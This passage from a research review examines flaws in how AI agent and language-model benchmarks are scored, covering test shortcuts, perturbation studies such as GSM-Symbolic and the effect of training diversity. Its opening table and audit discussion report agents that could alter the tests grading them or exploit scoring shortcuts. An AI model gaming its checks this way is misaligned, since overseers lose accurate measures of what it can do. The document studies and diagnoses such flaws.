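| Test | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | 38 points too high |
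| SWE-Lancer | Agents can alter the tests that mark their work | 100% possible without solving a task |
| WebArena | The checks accept answers padded with irrelevant text, and some empty ones | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, before repair | One check accepted the trace of an attack as proof that it had worked | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | The checks depend on websites that have since changed | 28 points too low |

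τ-bench tests customer-service agents that look up and change records. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow customers to change, and the right response is to leave the records alone. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves them alone. It therefore succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones, while an agent built on the language model GPT-4o succeeded on 35% of the airline tasks. If 38% counted as zero and 100% as one, in the way that Procgen's normalised score treats blind play, the GPT-4o agent would score about −0.05. Refusing an impossible request is a real skill, but this way of scoring can't distinguish it from silence.

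More recent audits have found similar problems. Shao and colleagues examined records of 2,385 runs from 15 tests, using a language model to look for shortcuts and then checking its findings against the records. Where they had a score for the same task without the shortcut, they calculated

G = S_exploit − S_intended

which is the part of the score that the shortcut accounts for. In the five cases with a usable comparison, G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest value came from a test that gave full marks to an empty submission, so the agent didn't need a strategy at all. These are individual cases, not averages, and several of the tests had no confirmed shortcut in any run.

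Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined the simulated tools in four agent tests. In MedAgentBench, which simulates a medical records system, an agent that submits a change gets a message that the system has carried it out, but no record changes. The grader relies on this message, so it can confirm that the agent sent the right request, but not that the request had the right effect. MedAgentBench's developers chose this simplification and documented it in their paper, but they don't tell the agent.

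In another of the four tests, τ²-bench, a tool that adds data to a phone plan is supposed to reject suspended lines, but the code for that check is switched off. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 sequences of actions that add data to a suspended line. The grader approved all of them with the faulty tool and rejected them once the tool worked as described. They stress that 1,120 is not a count of affected tasks, and none of the test's own reference solutions reaches the fault. The audit therefore shows that the scoring can reward the wrong behaviour, but not that it has distorted any published result.

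Shared scoring code can also make agents look worse than they are. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five tests had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts to be wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In most of the wrong verdicts, the agent had completed the task in a way that the checker didn't recognise. In the rest, the task was broken, as when an agent had to show the battery level on a simulated computer that had no battery data. The review covered only runs marked as failures, so it doesn't show how many runs were wrongly marked as successes.

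### Stable physics is also a regularity

Every CoinRun level has gravity, and the agent relies on it to come down after a jump. The agent would fail without gravity, but nobody would call this reliance cheating. Exploitation must therefore involve more than relying on a feature that all levels share.

Whether it is a problem to exploit a regularity depends partly on whether it holds wherever people intend to use the result. Gravity holds in every game of CoinRun, so an agent can rely on it there. Real datasets don't list causes before effects, so a method that depends on the order of the variables is useless outside the test.

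It also matters what the tester claims. However many standard CoinRun levels an agent completes, the tester can conclude only that it can finish CoinRun levels, not that it can find and collect coins, because the second claim also covers coins in other places.

Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a similar rule for simulated tools. A simplification is harmless if the interface describes it to the agent, and a defect if the software behaves differently from the interface's description. This rule works well for tools, which come with descriptions, but is harder to apply to CoinRun, where the agent has no instructions and has to infer the goal from the reward.

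That lack of instructions is also the best defence of the agents in these experiments. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the training levels do not determine which goal is correct, so an agent will learn the intended one only if its network and training method happen to favour it. A person who had played thousands of levels without an explanation might also conclude that the aim was to reach the end. The defence is fair, but the score still doesn't measure coin collecting. The designer can fix this by moving the coin in some of the levels.

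### Breaking the regularity

The most direct way to find out whether an agent depends on a regularity is to break it, keep the task the same, and measure again. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin but still rewarded the agent for reaching it. In the causal discovery example, the tester can shuffle the variables, which leaves the causes and effects unchanged. If C_broken is a set of instances with the regularity removed, the agent's loss is

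drop(π) = R(π, C_test) − R(π, C_broken)

A large drop in performance may mean that the agent relied on the regularity, or that breaking the regularity made the task harder. A maze with the cheese in a dead end might be difficult for any agent. The tester therefore needs a second agent that was trained with the regularity broken. If the second agent does well on the changed instances and the original does not, difficulty can't be the reason. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with some coins placed randomly, and these agents provide this comparison because they used the same network as the original agents and could collect coins that the originals ran past.

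It also helps to record how the agent fails. Langosco and colleagues counted levels where the agent died or got stuck separately from levels where it reached the end without the coin. An agent that was merely confused would have died or got stuck.

The change may also make the task easier, and then a steady score can be a bad sign. When the goal moved to the left-hand room of the key-and-door grid, the robot that fetches the key whether or not it is needed lost only a little of its return. That loss is more serious than it looks, because the planner's return rose.

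A fair test breaks only regularities that the claim about the agent doesn't depend on. To test a claim about collecting coins, the tester can change the coin's position, the background colour or the presence of an end wall, but not gravity or the controls. Reversing the left and right buttons, for example, would make almost any CoinRun agent fail, but it would show only that the agent had learned the controls. Changing gravity or the controls is fair if the claim is that the agent can adapt to new rules.

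The method's main weakness is that the tester has to think of the regularity first. Moving the coin is an obvious test to anyone who has heard of the problem, but few people would think of shuffling a table's columns without reading the generator's code. An agent that passes may also depend on another regularity that the tester didn't vary. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating audits whenever the agents change, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

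### Baselines that lack the skill

A tester can also look for regularities without naming them in advance, by running an agent that can't have the intended skill. Examples are the empty-reply agent on τ-bench and Procgen's blind agents.

Such a baseline can score perfectly on some multiple-choice puzzles. Suppose a program generates a visual puzzle whose answer is a large red square, and makes seven wrong options by changing one feature of that answer at a time. Some are small, some are blue and some are circles. If the program spreads the seven changes as evenly as possible across size, colour and shape, at least five of the eight options will still be large, at least five will be red and at least five will be square. Someone who saw only the options could pick the one with the most common size, colour and shape and be right every time, compared with 12.5% of the time by guessing at random.

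Testing on held-out puzzles from the same program would not expose this trick, but testing a model that sees only the options would. Using two sizes, two colours and two shapes, and offering all eight combinations, fixes the problem because each value then appears four times and the options contain no hint of the answer.

Whether a baseline with hidden input exposes a shortcut depends on which input the tester hides. A CoinRun agent that sees nothing does badly because running right still requires seeing the obstacles, so its low score doesn't show whether the agent needs to see the coin. An agent that sees everything except the coin would probably do about as well as a normal one on the standard levels. That result would have shown, without anyone moving a coin, that the levels don't require the agent to look for it.

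### Completing tasks and knowing the environment

Another approach is to ask the agent what it has learned about its surroundings. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Task2Quiz, which does this with generated text games. A program lays out rooms, objects, locks and keys, and adds useless objects as distractions. It then picks tasks that together lead the agent through as much of the game as possible. Afterwards the agent answers questions about where things are, which rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether a door or box is locked.

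The program built the world, so it can mark the answers without a human or a second model. It also checks what the agent could have found out. If the agent never entered the kitchen, it should answer a question about the apple there by saying that it can't know.

The test has 30 environments, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. These are the results for four language models from 2025 without any added memory system:

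| Model | Tasks completed | All questions correct | Questions about hidden properties correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% | 27.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% | 43.7% |

The model that completed the fewest tasks did best on the quiz, and the one that completed the most did worst. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easiest environments and far fewer in the hardest, while its quiz score stayed fairly steady. Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to how well an agent understands its environment. They attribute the low scores on hidden properties to a lack of exploration, since an agent has to try to open a box to find out that it is locked, and agents rarely do this unless the task requires it.

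The ranking needs some caution because the quiz is not the same for every agent. An agent that gets stuck early sees less of the world, so "can't know" is the right answer to more of its questions, which may be easier. This could explain part of Qwen3-32B's lead. With one of the added memory systems, it completed only 18.3% of the tasks, but its quiz score rose to 60.3%. The main results also lack a blind baseline, such as a model that answers the questions without having played, to show what score guessing alone can achieve.

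Even a fair quiz would measure something different from the regularity-breaking test. An agent could score badly without having exploited the generator, since a competent agent has no reason to learn what is in a box it doesn't need to open. An agent that has exploited the generator could also score well. The robot that always fetches the key could describe the board perfectly, including the fact that the goal is in the same room, and still go for the key first.

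## Does changing names, numbers and parts test language models?

People who test language models rarely know which questions are new to the model, whereas researchers who train a game-playing agent on 200 levels know that every other level is new to it. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text and seldom publish a full list of it, so a question that has been online for a year may be in the training data along with its answer.

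Surface variation is more informative in tests of language models than it was on the key-and-door grid, because changing the numbers in a question makes the published answer wrong for a model that remembers it but can't work it out.

Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the published questions, which it always gets right, and solves any other question with probability a. It then scores m + (1 − m)a on the published questions and a on fresh variants, so its accuracy falls by

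drop = m(1 − a)

A model that solves 80% of unfamiliar questions and has memorised 30% of the published ones loses only 6 percentage points when the questions are changed. A model that solves 95% of unfamiliar questions can't lose more than 5 points, even if it has memorised every published one. A small drop in a strong model's score therefore means that memorising raised the score only slightly, but the model may still have memorised many of the questions.

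### From a word problem to a template

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran a widely discussed test of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*. They started from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school maths questions that need only the four basic arithmetic operations.

In one question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the model has to work out how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The researchers turned the question into a template by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They gave each variable a range of values and added conditions, for example that the answer must be a whole number. A program could then fill in the template at random and calculate the new answer.

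They wrote templates for 100 questions and generated 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 tests of 100 questions each. They checked ten versions of every template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

Some harder versions contain extra clauses that change the calculation. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. One version lowers the price again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. Another keeps that change and takes 25% off bills above $10, which makes the answer $18. Unlike new names and numbers, which are surface variation, these clauses change the structure of the problem.

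A further set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The clause is surface variation for anyone who understands the question, since the same calculation still works, but it is a structural change for a model that turns every number it reads into an operation.

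### The results from 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples before every question. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
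| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Of the 25 models, 22 did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though often only slightly. Changing only the names left average scores close to the original ones. Changing the numbers lowered the scores and made them more variable, and changing both lowered them further.

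The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, generally didn't help. Training also did little for the harder questions. After the researchers trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, made from 50 separate templates, it became slightly better at questions with one extra clause and worse at questions with two.

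Mirzadeh and colleagues took all this as support for the hypothesis that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and don't carry out genuine logical reasoning.

### Chance and larger numbers

That conclusion drew a detailed reply from Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They objected first to the importance that the original paper gave to variation between the 50 tests. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores differed by about 15 points. But if a model has an 82.1% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, independently of the others, its score will have a standard deviation of

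√(100 × 0.821 × 0.179) ≈ 3.8

The measured standard deviation was 3.4, so ordinary errors are enough to explain the spread.

Chance could also explain many of the drops. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the 100 original questions right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. Its average of 82.1% on the new versions is within that range. If memorising were the only cause of the drop, the formula above would put the memorised share of the originals at about a third, but the interval allows anything from none to about 60%. Generating more variants would not narrow this interval, because there are still only 100 originals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

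Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found that three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful. The original paper gives Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B each the same average and standard deviation on the new versions as its instruction-tuned counterpart, which looks like a copying error because their scores on the original questions differ by 13 points or more. However, when Ivanova and colleagues compared groups of seven models, they found some evidence of an overall decline.

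They also noticed that the new questions could be harder. The toy template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't produce the original question, whose total is 62. They used a separate test of addition to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9, though it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

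Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined the whole set and confirmed that its numbers are larger than those in the original questions. They reran the comparison on 20 open models, using a statistical method that lets each template have its own difficulty, so it doesn't treat 50 versions of one question as 50 unrelated questions. Eight models showed a significant change, before any correction for running 20 tests.

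To measure how much of this was due to arithmetic, they added up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

The original toy problem uses the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62 and has a γ of about 5.1. A version with 80, 60, 70 and 300 requires the same procedure but has a γ of about 8.0. Once Długosz and colleagues controlled for γ, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also rewrote the worked examples in four other formats, and the effect disappeared in all four formats for five of the eight models. There were only two models for which they found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from training.

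In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their view, a model that understands a question should still get it right when only the names change, and Gemma2-9B did not do this reliably. Changing only the names also rules out larger numbers as the cause. This is a good argument that the model was unreliable, but it doesn't settle whether the model was reasoning, because a model that sometimes makes careless mistakes would produce the same pattern as one that relies on familiar wording.

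### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The critics did not dispute the drop on GSM-NoOp. Ivanova and colleagues found it significant for all 25 models and considered it the most interesting result in the paper.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the experimenters had Opus 4.6 write new clauses, which yielded 945 usable questions. These lowered accuracy much as the original ones had.

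They then had another model, GPT-5.5, remove every clause that a reasonable reader might use in the calculation. For example, it removed a clause about three of a basketball player's baskets turning out to be worth two points instead of three, but kept one about four of the boys being siblings of some of the girls. Only 117 questions remained, and on these the irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

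*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models. But it also tested the version of GPT-4o that was available when the original paper came out, and that model's drop disappeared too. Progress since 2024 can't explain that model's result, so the choice of clauses must matter a great deal.

The filtered test could miss a small effect, because with 117 questions and an accuracy of 95%, its margin of error is about 4 points. The filtering also depends on which model judges the clauses. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of them, while Opus 4.6 would have kept 36%. A language model asked to remove ambiguous clauses may also remove those most likely to mislead language models. In Oliver's case, ambiguity does little to excuse the error, because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

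*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) gives some independent evidence that stronger models cope better. It altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, making each kind of change gradually more severe. Only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when distracting context was added, and the stronger models mostly coped with changes of wording and format.

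The templates and the questions generated from them with new names and numbers have been public since 2024. A newer model may have trained on them, so a stable score from a 2026 model is weaker evidence than the same score would have been when the test was new.

### A recording that never looks at the screen

Agents that operate computers can succeed by repeating a sequence of actions. To find out how far this would get them, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded successful attempts by a leading model and replayed the same clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen:

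| Test | Leading model | Replayed recording |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone tasks) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone tasks with varied starting states) | 45.7% | 6.9% |

On OSWorld and MobileWorld, every attempt at a task begins in the same state, so a sequence that worked once will usually work again. The recording can even beat the model it came from, because the experimenter can keep one success out of several attempts. If the model solves task i with probability pᵢ and gets k attempts, a recording exists for that task with probability

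1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

For a model that succeeds on 30% of attempts at every task, five attempts are enough to record solutions to about 83% of them.

D'Oro and colleagues at Meta built DigiWorld to prevent this. Each of its 15 simulated phone apps has about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens. Combined with the tasks, these make more than 3.2 million configurations. This is almost all surface variation, yet it cut the recording's success rate to 6.9%. The leading model still completed 45.7% of the tasks, which shows that it was not just replaying actions.

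### AndroidWorld's parameters

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler kind of variation. It has 116 task templates across 20 Android apps. In one, the agent must send a given message to a given phone number. In another, it must create a calendar event with a particular date, hour, title, description and length. A seed determines the values, which can also affect what is on the phone at the start. For each template, the researchers wrote code that prepares the phone and checks the result, for example by looking for the right message in the messaging app's database.

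Everything else stays the same. The agent always uses a simulated Pixel 6 phone with Android 13 and fixed versions of the apps, and the clock starts at 15:34 on 15 October 2023. This makes results repeatable, but buttons and menus also generally stay in the same places.

A recording that replayed the same taps exactly would fail on many of these tasks because it would send the old message to the old number. A script that copied the new number and message from the instruction, and otherwise repeated the same taps, would probably do much better. It would not need to understand the messaging app, and the test would not reveal this however many phone numbers it used. D'Oro and colleagues give AndroidWorld only partial credit for variability because it doesn't vary data, appearance and starting state independently.

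Even so, Rawles and colleagues report that their agent's performance varied significantly between conditions, mainly because the task parameters changed. An agent's score on one set of parameter values is therefore an unreliable guide to its score on another. The best agent in their paper completed 30.6% of the tasks, compared with 80% for people, but those figures date from 2024.

### Combining faults in τ²-bench

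A generator can also assemble each task from smaller parts instead of filling in blanks. Barres and Dong (2025) did this in *τ²-Bench* for a simulated telephone company, where an agent helps a customer with a technical problem. Their program combines basic components into tasks that it can check automatically, so they can control how complicated each task is and ensure that the tasks cover the whole domain.

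Suppose ten faults, such as a phone in flight mode or a data allowance that has run out, can occur in any combination. That gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different problems. The faults, repairs, tools and company rules stay the same throughout. If the repairs don't interfere with each other, an agent can solve all 1,023 problems by checking for the ten faults in turn. An agent that stops after the first repair would still fail when there are several faults, and longer combinations test whether an agent can keep track of what it has done.

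τ²-bench also varies who can act. In the usual version, some of the controls are on the customer's phone, so the agent has to tell the customer what to do and find out what happened. In another version, the agent has all the controls. Barres and Dong found that performance dropped significantly when the customer had to act as well. This change is structural, because an agent that knows every repair still needs a way to guide someone else through it. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the difficulty comes from working with the customer, which an average over random combinations of faults would hide.

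### Separating kinds of novelty

*OMEGA* (2025) makes such comparisons the basis of a maths test. Its problem generators produce matching training and test sets for three kinds of generalisation:

- Exploratory problems need a familiar method on a more complex case.
- Compositional problems need two skills that the model has practised separately.
- Transformative problems need a new method because the familiar one fails or takes too long.

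For example, someone who has learned to add numbers one at a time can use the same method on a longer list. But adding every whole number from 1 to a trillion requires a different method, such as the formula n(n + 1)/2.

When the researchers trained models from the Qwen family on these sets, the models improved notably on exploratory problems, to a limited extent on compositional ones, and little or not at all on transformative ones. A single average over all the problems would have hidden these differences. The results are for particular models from 2025 and don't show what the strongest models can do now. As with SCAN, the models' earlier training may have included the supposedly new methods.

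*A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) isolates a different ability, recognising when an old procedure applies to a new task. The benchmark uses household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based game. A system with a record of how to clean an apple and put it in a cabinet should recognise that it can use that record to clean a salt shaker and put it in a drawer. People often failed to make this kind of connection between the general's story and the tumour problem.

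In the main comparison, Krishnan stored records of 78 attempts and searched them with 18 tasks that involved familiar objects and 18 that involved new ones. The systems returned five records per task, and GPT-5 judged which were relevant. Krishnan scored the systems by mean average precision, which is higher when relevant records appear nearer the top. If the first and third records are relevant and the other three are not, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 2, or about 0.83.

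| What the system compared | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, task details and a summary | 0.844 | 0.592 |
| Shared words, using the standard BM25 method | 0.815 | 0.469 |
| Summary of the procedure without object names | 0.754 | 0.671 |

The system that did best with familiar objects dropped from 84% to 59% when the objects were new. GPT-5's summaries were the worst of the six methods with familiar objects and the best with new ones. They were written to leave out details such as apples and cabinets, so changing the objects made less difference.

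These results come from a small text-matching model, not from an agent that had to carry out the tasks. The comparison was also uneven, since some tasks with new objects had only two relevant records, while the familiar ones consistently had more. Krishnan built a second test of 40 tasks that all had enough relevant records, and the two methods tested scored 0.79 and 0.72. But all 40 tasks were unseen and the collection of records was larger, so this test can't confirm the size of the drop. GPT-5 and human judges also agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.178, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

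### When the public generator supplies the training data

Generated tests protect against memorising individual questions, but a developer can still train a model on questions from the same generator. *Reasoning Gym* (2025), for example, is a public library of more than 100 generators for problems in areas such as algebra, logic and games, each with code that checks the answers. It is designed for training as well as testing, and users can adjust the difficulty.

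Suppose one developer trains a model on a million problems from these generators and tests it on new seeds, while another developer tests a model that has never seen problems from these generators. The first model may score higher because it has learned the format of the questions, the usual range of answers and a method for each generator. It has improved at these problems, but its higher score doesn't show that it is better at reasoning in general. The two scores are comparable only if the developers disclose what they trained on.

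At low difficulty, new seeds may produce problems that were already in the training set. There are only 90 × 90 = 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers. If a generator picks each with equal probability, 10,000 training problems will cover about 71% of them, so most test problems will be exact repeats. Using more digits prevents the repetition, but the same method still solves the problems.

A tester who controls the training can hold back entire generators or difficulty levels instead of seeds. If someone else trained the model, the tester can write a new generator and keep it private until the test is over, so that the developer can't train on it. Neither precaution guarantees that the method for solving the problems is new to the model.

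### Reading a stable score

If a model does as well on fresh variants as on the published questions, little of its score can come from memorised answers. But an average can hide how the errors are distributed. Suppose a test has 50 versions of each of 100 templates, and a model gets 90% of the 5,000 questions right. It might solve 90 templates every time and the other ten never, in which case it probably lacks a method for those ten. Or it might have a 10% chance of error on every question, so that it gets all 50 versions of a given template right only about 0.5% of the time, even though it has a method for every template. Reporting the share of templates that a model solves every time would distinguish the two cases, and it would address Mirzadeh and colleagues' concern about reliability more directly than an average.

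Neither measure shows what the model would do if the procedure changed. Llama3-8B-instruct's score barely changed with new names and numbers, going from 74.0% to 74.6%, but it fell to 28.3% with two extra clauses.

Some of that fall is expected because longer calculations offer more chances for error. If the standard questions take four steps and each step is equally reliable, a score of 74.6% means the model gets each step right about 93% of the time. Two more steps would lower the score to about 64%, and it would take about 17 steps in total to lower it to 28.3%. So the added clauses must have made the questions harder in some way besides their length, perhaps because the model had to work out which price or discount applied.

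## Which kinds of variation in training carry over to new environments?

Training on varied questions doesn't always prepare a model for new ones. For example, training Phi-3.5 on maths questions with one extra clause didn't help it answer questions with two extra clauses. To find out which kinds of variety help, an experimenter has to change one kind at a time and keep the amount of training the same. Several groups tried this in 2026, and their results don't all agree.

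### Content, structure and worlds

He and colleagues, who give each environment a signature made up of its tools, state format, rules and success check, trained language models on varying numbers of environments. They distinguish three levels of difference:

- New content means a new seed or starting state, with the signature unchanged.
- New structure means a new signature. For example, one Python tool shows its full output and another cuts it off after 200 characters.
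- A new world is a different code repository, app or website with its own data.

They turn the success rate p on held-out tasks into a loss, L = −log p, so a success rate of 20% gives a loss of 1.61 and 40% gives 0.92. They then fit the curve

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the number of environments, K is a constant and L∞ is the loss that would remain however many environments they added. The rest of the loss is reducible. Each doubling of D multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−α), so a larger exponent α means faster improvement. They put L∞ at about 0.10, which corresponds to a success rate of 90%.

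The table gives their exponents, including those for adding tasks and for repeating attempts at the same tasks. The last two columns follow from the formula:

| What increases | Exponent | Cut in reducible loss per doubling | A success rate of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.07 | 5% | 21% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% | 22% |
| Tasks (mathematics and coding) | 0.26 | 16% | 26% |
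| Structures (software repair, websites and apps) | 0.28 | 18% | 26% |
| Structures (mathematics and coding) | 0.41 | 25% | 29% |
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% | 30% |

At these rates, halving the reducible loss would take about five times as many worlds, 12 times as many structures (at the lower exponent), or 20,000 times as many seeds. The last figure extrapolates far beyond the data, since the experiment tested only 8 to 256 seeds.

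More environments could also help simply because they come with more training. To rule this out, He and colleagues gave every run in the main experiment the same 10,240 tasks, the same number of attempts and 1,000 updates of the model. Each environment was visited 32,000 times in a run with 8 environments, compared with 1,000 times in a run with 256. The amount of computation differed by about 4% at most.

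The low exponent for content, 0.07, is for adding seeds when the model already has thousands of different tasks to practise on. A new maths problem counts as a new task in this experiment, and adding tasks had an exponent of 0.26, so the low figure doesn't show that new problems are useless.

This also does not contradict the CoinRun results. CoinRun levels differ only in content by this definition, yet agents that trained on more of them did much better on new ones. Those agents learned from scratch and were tested in the same game. He et al. started with language models that already had many general skills, and their software repair and app tests used repositories or apps absent from training.

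The benefits of varied environments and varied tasks also depend on each other. He and colleagues found that adding tasks improved performance very little when there were few environments. This fits the argument by Zhang and colleagues that more tasks inside one fixed environment do not generally teach an agent to adapt to other environments.

They also tested whether a model needs to see each structural feature only once. Their generator for mathematics and coding varies four features, such as how the tool reports results, and their values can be combined in 384 ways. Training on 16 environments that included every value led to a success rate of 27.8%. Training on 48 that included every pair of values led to 31.6%, and training on 256 led to 34.5%. Further combinations therefore helped even when the training set already included every pair of values.

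### Trading variants for worlds

The clearest evidence for the value of new worlds doesn't depend on a fitted curve. He and colleagues kept the number of environments at 64 and the amount of training constant, and replaced structural variants of a few worlds with variants of more worlds. These were the success rates:

| Training environments | Software repair | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
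| 1 world, 64 variants | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 worlds, 32 variants each | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
| 4 worlds, 16 variants each | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 worlds, 8 variants each | 26.1% | 36.5% | not tested |

The software test used 12 repositories, none of which appeared in training, and each task in the app test needed at least one unfamiliar app, so these gains carried over to new environments. The website result is weaker evidence, because He and colleagues describe their web test as new tasks on the same five sites that supplied the training environments. Training on four sites instead of one therefore also covered more of the test sites.

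Most of the benefit came from the first few repositories. Going from four to eight added only 0.9 percentage points, and the printed confidence intervals for those two results overlap slightly, although the paper says that none do.

### Success rates that don't fit the curves

Other success rates in the same paper are hard to reconcile with its exponents. In a preliminary experiment on mathematics and coding, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 28.1% of the time after training on 64 environments and 31.2% after training on 256. With an exponent of 0.41 and a floor of 0.10, the rate should have risen to about 47%. The measured improvement corresponds to an exponent of about 0.07, the same as the paper reports for content alone.

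A higher floor can't explain the difference, although it would make the curve flatten sooner. He and colleagues also calculated the slopes between neighbouring points of the main experiment without fitting a floor, and they were just as steep.

The preliminary experiment doesn't show the reported ranking either. Quadrupling the number of attempts per task from 2 to 8 added 5.2 points, compared with 3.1 points for environments and 3.0 for tasks. The comparison isn't fair, because each increase started at a different point on its curve and more attempts meant more training. Even so, the exponents need independent confirmation before anyone uses them to predict success rates.

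One result supports the curves. He and colleagues used them to choose a mixture of training data for a larger model. They predicted a success rate of 51.7% and measured 51.3%. Spending almost the whole budget on repeated attempts gave 42.9%. But this run tested the recipe as a whole, so it can't confirm the individual exponents.

He and colleagues claim only that the exponents come in a certain order, not that their values apply elsewhere. They report that adding environments helped more than adding tasks, and adding tasks helped more than repeating attempts, in all 21 settings they tried, which varied the training method, subject and model. But the work is a single preprint, its models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and it used at most 11 real worlds. They say the results may change for leading models.

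### Layouts, objects and recipes

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Banyan, a grid world that gives the experimenter finer control over what changes. The agent has to make a goal object by combining other objects or transforming them one at a time. It sees the whole map and the name of the goal object, but not the recipe. If it combines two objects in a way that isn't in the recipe, it can lose something it needs, and the episode ends with a penalty.

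A task has three parts, which the program can vary separately:

- The layout consists of the walls and the starting positions of the objects.
- The object assignment determines which objects go into the recipe.
- The topology is the shape of the recipe. For example, an agent might have to join two objects and then transform the result, or transform each of them before joining them.

The rules for what happens when two objects meet are the same in every task. Seth and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore keep the same order of steps when the layout or the objects change, but needs a new order when the topology changes. In the terms used here, changes to layout or objects are surface variation and changes to topology are structural, at least for an agent that has learned which objects combine.

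In each experiment, the agent trained on one set of tasks and then continued training on a second set. To see how well its learning carried over, Seth and colleagues measured the transfer gap:

Δ = S_start(second set) − S_end(first set)

S_end is the success rate at the end of training on the first set, and S_start is the rate at the beginning of the second. An agent that finishes the first set at 80% and starts the second at 30% has a transfer gap of −0.5. A gap of zero means that the agent's success rate is the same before and after the change of tasks. Like the generalisation gap, the transfer gap has to be read alongside the success rates.

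More variety in the training set narrowed the transfer gap for all three parts of the task. Adding layouts and adding object assignments had similar effects, while adding topologies seemed to help learning especially.

The difference was clearer when Seth and colleagues trained agents on the second set of tasks and then retested them on the first. Agents that had trained on more topologies did markedly better on the old tasks, while the number of layouts or object assignments had no visible effect. The pattern was the same for PPO and for a second learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action.

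These experiments measured transfer only along the dimension that had varied in training. An agent trained on many layouts was tested on 10,000 new layouts, and one trained on many topologies was tested on 256 new topologies. The results show that training on varied layouts prepares an agent for other layouts, but not whether it helps with a new kind of recipe. They therefore leave open whether surface variation can teach structural generalisation.

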